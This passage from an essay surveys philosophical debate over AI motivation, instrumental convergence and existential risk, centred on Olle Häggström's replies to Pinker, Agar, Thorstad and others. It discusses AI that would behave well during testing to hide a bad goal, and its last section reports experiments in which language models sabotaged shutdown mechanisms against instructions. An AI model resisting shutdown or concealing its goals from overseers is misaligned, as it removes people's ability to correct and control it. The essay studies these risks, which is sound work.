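At the workshop, Pinker said that a machine with the goal of surviving would do anything to survive, even destroy us. His solution was "don't build such stupid systems!" Häggström was disappointed, because about twenty minutes earlier he had explained why an AI would probably try to survive even if nobody gave it that goal. If the convergence thesis is true, leaving survival out of an AI's programmed goals does not solve the problem.

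Pinker makes a better argument when he writes that engineers design machines to satisfy many conditions at once. Suppose an AI has the goal of making paperclips but gives far more weight to human life. It still has a reason to keep running, but it will not kill anyone to do so. The danger of an instrumental goal therefore depends on the final goals it serves, and the dispute is about whether people can choose the right final goals and build them into an AI.

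Häggström considers both steps extremely difficult. Installing the goals is a technical problem, while choosing them is an ethical one that also requires deciding who gets to choose and by what procedure. He also cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that human values are fragile, so getting them slightly wrong in a superintelligence could be catastrophic. Because the work might take decades, he thinks it should start now even if superintelligence is also decades away. He grants that one could read Pinker's advice as support for alignment research, but thinks it gives the false impression that the problem needs no serious attention.

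Both men appeal to Stuart Russell. Pinker likes Russell's remark that civil engineers do not talk about building "bridges that don't fall down", because that is what building bridges means. In the 2019 email, he also cited Russell's "reasons for optimism" to argue that the fears are misconceived. Häggström (2019), in *Some notes on Pinker's response to Phil Torres*, points out that Russell was listing ways to avert a risk he takes very seriously. Häggström reads Russell correctly. The remark about bridges expresses a standard for AI developers to meet, but Pinker treats it as a prediction that they will meet it.

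Pinker also counts on testing to catch a bad goal before an AI has much power. But training might make an AI behave well only in situations like the tests, and developers who looked only at the test results would wrongly think they had solved the problem. If the framework is right, an AI with a bad goal would also have a reason to behave well during testing.

### Agar's reason to expect a solution

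The philosopher Nicholas Agar defends optimism more carefully in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016). He accepts that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, and that if one formed the goal of wiping out humanity, people could probably do little to stop it. But he argues that Bostrom's thought experiments support only this conditional claim, and do not show that AI research is likely to produce a machine with such a goal.

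Agar distinguishes unsolved problems that we can reasonably expect to solve from those we cannot. In 2015 the best electric car could travel 435 kilometres on one charge. Nobody knew exactly how to build a much better battery, but engineers knew where the improvement would come from. Time travel is a problem of the second kind, so nobody should build cages for a live Tyrannosaurus on the assumption that someone will invent it. Agar thinks controlling AI is like improving the battery, a problem we can reasonably expect to solve.

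His reason is that machines will become capable agents gradually. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as an answer but could not plan a trip there. Agar calls such a system a clumsy agent. He expects the first AIs with bad goals to be clumsy too, so people will notice and correct them. If an AI researching cancer decided to cause the disease, it might reveal this by abruptly advising people to smoke and use sunbeds. Programmers could then rewrite the faulty code, much as parents correct a child, but with better access to the AI's mind than parents have to a child's. As AIs became more skilled, they could also keep one another in check.

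Agar does not claim that the risk is zero. He compares AI research to a morning jog, which slightly raises the chance of a heart attack that day but is worth it for most healthy people. He expects the solution to come from progress in AI, so he thinks delaying research would also delay the solution.

Agar's argument is better than Pinker's because it explains how people would find the mistakes. Researchers have had many chances to study and correct imperfect systems, as Agar predicted. But unlike a battery with a short range, an AI with a bad goal may have a reason to hide the flaw. Agar's programmers also need to find the faulty code, but Häggström notes that engineers who build deep-learning systems usually do not understand how those systems reason, so there may be no line of code that states the goal.

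We may not get much warning from an AI's clumsiness either. In his 2021 post on the common sense argument, Häggström describes an AI that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes through a maze. It played at a superhuman level but had apparently not learned that a box pushed into a corner is stuck permanently, which every human player soon notices. He suggests that skill with language may matter more for gaining power than everyday competence, since people control much of the world through language. An AI that could not make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen might still be very good at persuading people.

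Agar and Häggström are closer than their conclusions suggest. Häggström calls for work on alignment rather than a halt to AI research, and Agar is glad that some people worry about the problem, though he compares them to people who worry about alien invasion. Batteries improve because companies pay engineers to improve them, so expecting a solution to the control problem on the same grounds means assuming that many people are working on it.

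### Three points answered only on the blog

In a blog post of October 2017, Häggström answers three points that Pinker made at the workshop but that the essay omits. The first was about the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because many stored only the last two digits of the year. No global catastrophe followed, and Pinker saw a lesson in this for AI. He also speculated that people who discuss AI risk are competing for status and research grants.

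Häggström's main reply to both arguments is that climate-change deniers argue in the same way, a parallel he credits to his friend Björn Bengtsson. He concedes that the evidence for climate risk is much stronger. The comparison is more of an insult than a refutation, but both arguments are easy to refute. Freitas-Groff (2018), in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, observes that past mistaken predictions cannot justify dismissing every new worry. Programmers also spent years fixing the millennium bug, so it is a poor example of a danger that people could safely have ignored. Researchers who want grants may still be right about the risks they describe.

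Pinker's third point was that AI doom stories give the machine a typically male psychology, when it might equally turn out compassionate and motherly. He had already complained of "a parochial alpha-male psychology" in his answer to the Edge website's question *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). Shermer (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, quotes his suggestion that AI might develop "along female lines". Häggström finds the distinction barely more relevant than the sex of the next planet astronomers discover. The convergence thesis explains why. The paperclip maximiser takes over the world only because doing so produces more paperclips, not because it has an urge to dominate anyone.

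### Should people keep quiet about the risk?

Pinker also argued at the workshop that warnings about AI could do harm. The public already has nuclear war and climate change to worry about, and another global threat might overwhelm people and make them give up on the future.

Häggström allows that this may have some merit, but asks whether the risk is real. If it is spurious, nobody should waste time on it, whether or not the public feels overwhelmed. If it is real, Pinker is recommending that we ignore something that could kill us all. Surviving the nuclear threat and solving the climate crisis would be worth much less if an AI catastrophe followed. If we do not know, Häggström thinks we should discuss the question openly and try to find out, as Pinker's own Enlightenment values require.

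The first two cases are straightforward, but we are in the last one, and Häggström deals with it too quickly. If the risk were tiny and the public's despair were severe, some restraint might be sensible. But Pinker offered no evidence that the despair would be severe, and nobody can judge the size of the risk without studying it. His argument also works better against frightening the general public than against informing lawmakers, who were the audience in Brussels.

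Häggström returned to the problem in *On optimism and pessimism* (2024), after Yudkowsky announced that he saw little hope of survival. At first Häggström worried that this would demoralise the alignment researchers who admired Yudkowsky, and thought Yudkowsky should have shown more humility. A graph by Chris Olah, a safety researcher at Anthropic, changed his mind. Olah's scale for the difficulty of alignment runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo project and the mathematical problem P versus NP, to impossible. Nobody knows where alignment belongs on the scale, so Olah recommends spreading one's belief across it and trying to narrow the range.

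Häggström concluded that an expert who expects the worst should say so. If Yudkowsky pretended to be more hopeful, he might contribute to a false consensus, and a developer might then release an AI that looked safe in the laboratory but was not. Häggström still considers Yudkowsky overconfident, but thinks people can ask no more of him than his honest judgement.

Häggström acknowledges that pessimism about solving alignment may discourage some researchers, but he expects many to continue because the problem is so interesting. He thinks pessimism about whether humanity can agree not to build a dangerous AI is worse, because it can be self-fulfilling. A company or country that expects its rivals to race ahead has less reason to hold back.

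His example is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a report in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, urged the United States to race towards AGI. Häggström admired its account of the leading laboratories but objected that Aschenbrenner was hopeful about alignment and treated Chinese restraint as practically impossible. When a reader asked for evidence that China would cooperate, Häggström admitted that he had little evidence either way. He suggested that the Communist Party might not want to build an AI that could compete with Xi Jinping for power.

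## Weak points of the framework: Häggström's concessions and later criticism

Häggström's reply to Pinker depends on a theory of AI motivation that he has never presented as proven. In the 2018 essay, he calls the theory open to revision and concedes that any prediction about a superintelligence's goals is partly speculation.

Häggström (2018) then examined the theory's problems in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, which appeared online in October 2018 and in the journal *Foresight* the following March. He considers self-referential goals, an argument from physics, moral realism and the messiness of human motivation. He concludes that both of the framework's theses are open to criticism, but that the criticisms are "far from conclusive". He recommends caution about the predictions and more work on when the theses hold.

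### Self-referential goals

Häggström allows one exception to the orthogonality thesis in the essay, an AI whose goal is to be less intelligent than a dog. Such an AI cannot remain superintelligent for long, because it achieves its goal by making itself stupid. It is also an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis, since it has a reason to avoid improving itself.

The exception barely weakens the orthogonality thesis, which covers only "almost any" goal, and nobody is likely to build an AI in order to make it stupid. A more useful exception would be an AI whose final goal included letting people switch it off. It would have no general reason to resist being switched off, so the convergence thesis would not apply to it in the usual way. But developers would still have to install that goal correctly.

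### Tegmark's challenge from physics

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, doubts that an AI would keep its goals as its understanding grew. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Tegmark, 2014) describes an imaginary AI whose goal is to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance, but later works out how human consciousness operates and discovers that there are no souls, so it can no longer use its goal to decide what to do. Tegmark suspects that a goal such as making human life as meaningful as possible could fail in the same way.

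He also compares the AI's goal to the "goal" of our genes. People know that natural selection shaped them to reproduce, but they use contraceptives anyway because they care about their own desires and not about spreading their genes. An AI that understood its origins might similarly find its programmed goal banal and look for loopholes.

Finally, Tegmark questions whether anyone can define a final goal for the whole future. Winning a chess game is a clear goal because the game ends. A precise goal for the universe would specify how all its particles should be arranged at the end of time, but time may have no end. Physicists can define some quantities exactly, such as entropy or computing capacity, but people would not want an AI to maximise them. Humans are not the best arrangement of matter for any known quantity of this kind, so an AI that maximised one could increase it further by eliminating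 us.

These arguments threaten goal preservation and, more fundamentally, the idea of a final goal, on which both theses depend. In the soul example, however, the AI's old goal stops ranking its options without the AI choosing a better one, and the framework does not predict what the AI would do next. This gap is serious for goals built on disputed concepts, which include most of the human values that developers would like to install, but it matters much less for a goal like making paperclips.

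The comparison with genes is less convincing. Evolution gave people a desire for sex, not the goal of spreading their genes, so someone who uses contraceptives has not abandoned a final goal. The example better supports a different worry, that a process that selects for one thing can produce an agent that wants another. Tegmark takes no comfort from his arguments and concludes that a safe superintelligence may be even harder to build than it appears.

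### When an AI would gain by changing its goal

Goal preservation fails more clearly when an AI has to bargain. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that promises to reward a woman called Alice if she treats it well. Once she has done so, the AI gains nothing by rewarding her. Alice foresees this and treats the AI badly.

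Suppose that Alice's cooperation would gain the AI 100 paperclips and that rewarding her would use up 10 (the numbers are invented). The AI ends up with 90 paperclips if she trusts it to reward her, and none if she doesn't. It could win her trust by visibly rewriting its goal to include a heavy penalty for breaking promises. A paperclip maximiser therefore has a reason to stop caring only about paperclips.

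This works only if the AI cares how others treat it and those others can see at least part of its goal. According to Miller and colleagues, an AI far more powerful than everyone else would not have this reason to change its goal. An AI with a few strong rivals would probably adjust its goal somewhat. In fierce competition, AIs that started with very different goals might all end up with nearly the same one, designed for survival.

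Miller and colleagues therefore distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. The strong version holds that almost any goal and level of intelligence are compatible in any environment. The weak version holds only that each such combination is possible in some environment. Their examples count against only the strong version.

The prospect of bargaining with an AI should not reassure people much. In *New AI paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy*, Häggström (2020) quotes the published abstract, which ends with "Nothing in our analysis weakens arguments concerning the risks of AGI." Bargaining protects people only while they have something to bargain with and can check the AI's goals, and deep learning makes those goals difficult to check.

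### The messiness of human motivation

Humans are the most intelligent agents we know, and they fit the framework badly. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) observes that people lack clear insight into their final goals, if they have any. Many try one aim in life after another until something seems to suit them, and others easily influence the choice. If a superintelligence were like this, we could predict little about its behaviour from theses about final goals.

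Many people also lack the drives that the framework predicts. *AI prediction case study 5* points out that Omohundro cited the human desire for self-improvement as evidence for his theory. But people who reject high-powered careers or sacrifice mental ability for other pleasures should count as evidence against it. Dismissing this evidence requires assuming that superintelligent AIs would differ from these people, or that these people would acquire the drives if they became superintelligent.

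Häggström replies that human flexibility about goals may be a symptom of confusion rather than greater intelligence. The closest human equivalent he can find to a paperclip maximiser's dedication is an addict who robs his mother to buy heroin. Another reply, based on Omohundro's theory, is that an AI with confused motives would usually achieve more by becoming rational, so it has a reason to make them coherent.

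An AI needs some standard for resolving conflicts among its desires. It could make them consistent in several ways, and the framework does not specify which it would choose. This is a bigger problem for AIs that acquire their motives in training than for the paperclip maximiser, whose programmers gave it one explicit goal.

### Would a superintelligence see that its goal was wrong?

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon turn the human ability to reconsider goals into an objection to the whole argument for existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument from two premises:

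- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. A machine needs general intelligence to escape human control, meaning the full range of human abilities at a higher level. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving a given goal. The argument is therefore invalid, because it uses the word in two senses.

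Müller and Cannon think that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout does not repair the argument. An AI with general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them on ethical grounds, as people do. A chess program with only instrumental intelligence never considers anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could win more often by killing all humans. They ask why an AI capable of these thoughts could not also realise that some things are more important than winning.

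Häggström answers that a Go-playing AI could consider the idea that killing everyone is bad even if it makes no difference to the number of games won, but would not necessarily accept it. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, but whether this idea is false depends on what "bad" means. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", the idea is false. If it means "breaks the Ten Commandments", the AI can agree that the idea is true and not care. Häggström therefore thinks that both premises need only instrumental intelligence.

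This answers the charge of ambiguity, provided there is no moral truth that would motivate an AI regardless of its goals. Häggström calls the alternative the "Moral Realism Tall Order", because it requires three disputed philosophical views to all be true. Objective moral truths must exist (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover them (moral cognitivism, in his usage), and any such agent must act on them once it knows them (moral internalism). If all three were true, a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximiser would give up its goal, unless maximising paperclips happened to be morally right.

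Häggström is sceptical of this combination, but he admits that part of his own defence is circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a paperclip-maximising AI could not work out that preserving ecosystems was a worthier goal. Häggström answered that an AI that switched for that reason would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. He now concedes that this answer assumes an AI can have a stable final goal, which is part of the theory he is defending.

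An AI that obeyed objective morality might not spare us either. If morality required as much pleasure as possible, the AI might convert all matter, including human brains, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggested one intermediate possibility to Häggström, that an AI's goal might drift towards one of a limited number of stable goals. Alignment would then require starting the AI close to a good one.

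Häggström concludes that uncertainty about morality lowers the risk but does not remove it. He estimates the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at roughly 10 per cent. Someone who put the risk at 10 per cent if the Tall Order is false and at zero if it is true, and who gave the Tall Order a 20 per cent chance, would still estimate the overall risk at 8 per cent. Moral realism is therefore a good reason to stop worrying only for someone confident that all three views are true and that morality favours human survival.

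### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but doubts that this makes AI an existential threat. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents will therefore pursue power.
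- They will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently, if they succeed.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Similarly, an AI might find power useful and still not think it worth a catastrophe. This is a better version of Pinker's point that engineers design machines to satisfy many conditions at once. Häggström's argument for convergent goals mainly supports the claim that power is useful. To get from there to catastrophe, he also has to show that the AI would care far too little about people.

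Thorstad doubts that training will produce such an AI. He thinks a small flaw, such as caring slightly too much about people drinking green tea, would be harmless. He acknowledges that AIs have learned the wrong lessons. For example, one AI was supposed to minimise the number of dry tomatoes it could see and learned to put a bucket over its head. But he notes that many such examples involve very simple systems, whereas language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It said it would not give everyone tumours to speed up its research.

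That answer is weak evidence, because a model can describe the right action without being disposed to take it, and a superintelligence with a bad goal would have good reason to answer the same way. Thorstad is more convincing when he criticises attempts to prove mathematically that AIs will seek power.

The best-known attempt is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified version, an AI can switch itself off for good, or stay on and then settle permanently in state A or state B. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these three outcomes. Being off has the highest reward in two of them, so staying on is best in the other four. If staying on led to 99 possible outcomes, it would be best in 99 per cent of the assignments. Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind and conjectured that AIs would tend to accumulate resources at the expense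 of others.

Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is very different from disempowering humanity. He also asks what would happen if programmers replaced the "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the AI can never leave. If Dreamland had ten states in the simplified version, where the AI only counts sheep, there would be twelve outcomes, and five-sixths of the possible reward orderings would put a Dreamland state first. By the theorem's logic, most AIs would then go there willingly. Either they really would, and the problem is easy to fix, or counting outcomes is a poor guide to what an AI will do.

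His best objection is that we can learn little from shuffled rewards about the AIs that training is likely to produce. If someone would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, their upbringing made the opposite preference unlikely, even though there are many ways to harm old ladies.

J. Dmitri Gallow tests the convergence thesis in *Instrumental Convergence?* by using decision theory to ask what rational agents would tend to do if their desires were chosen at random. He finds that they would tend to preserve their desires, as Bostrom expected, and to prefer choices that keep options open and leave less to chance. But he doesn't find that they would tend to pursue the other instrumental goals on Bostrom's list, and he concludes that the results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly at best. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering humans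 might reduce an AI's options because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

Thorstad and Gallow make it much harder to claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. Their arguments weaken Häggström's position less, because he wrote when he announced the *Foresight* paper that the framework predicts only what might plausibly happen. Thorstad's optimism also assumes that an AI able to learn morality would come to care about it, an inference Häggström rejected in his reply to Müller and Cannon. Whether training produces AIs that care about people is largely an empirical question.

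### Tests on existing AI models

Researchers have begun to look for convergent goals in language models. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, even when their instructions told them not to interfere with it. In some versions of the test, the sabotage rate reached 97 per cent.

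In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of the experiment. They argued that the models had received conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told the models explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the sabotage stopped.

Their result makes it unlikely that a strong drive to survive explains the behaviour. The result fits the convergence thesis better, since a model that disables a shutdown to finish its work is treating survival as an instrumental goal. But the model may instead have learned in training to remove whatever blocks a task, without reasoning about survival. The experiment shows that the behaviour can appear without anyone programming it, and that clear instructions could still prevent it in these models.

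The framework is difficult to test because it predicts that even an AI with a bad goal will behave well during tests. A model that allowed every shutdown would therefore not settle whether the framework is right. The philosopher John Danaher compared such a hidden goal to a religious argument that apparently pointless suffering may serve a divine purpose beyond our understanding. In both cases, appearances may mislead us because a far more intelligent being understands the world better than we do. In a 2015 blog post, Häggström called the parallel "highly worrying" and admitted that he did not know what to make of it.

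The comparison is fair if people treat every reassuring test result as possible deception. But researchers can also study models too weak to deceive them reliably. If more capable models followed clear instructions and showed no growing tendency to resist control, that would be evidence against the framework's more alarming predictions, though weaker evidence about a machine much more intelligent than any tested.
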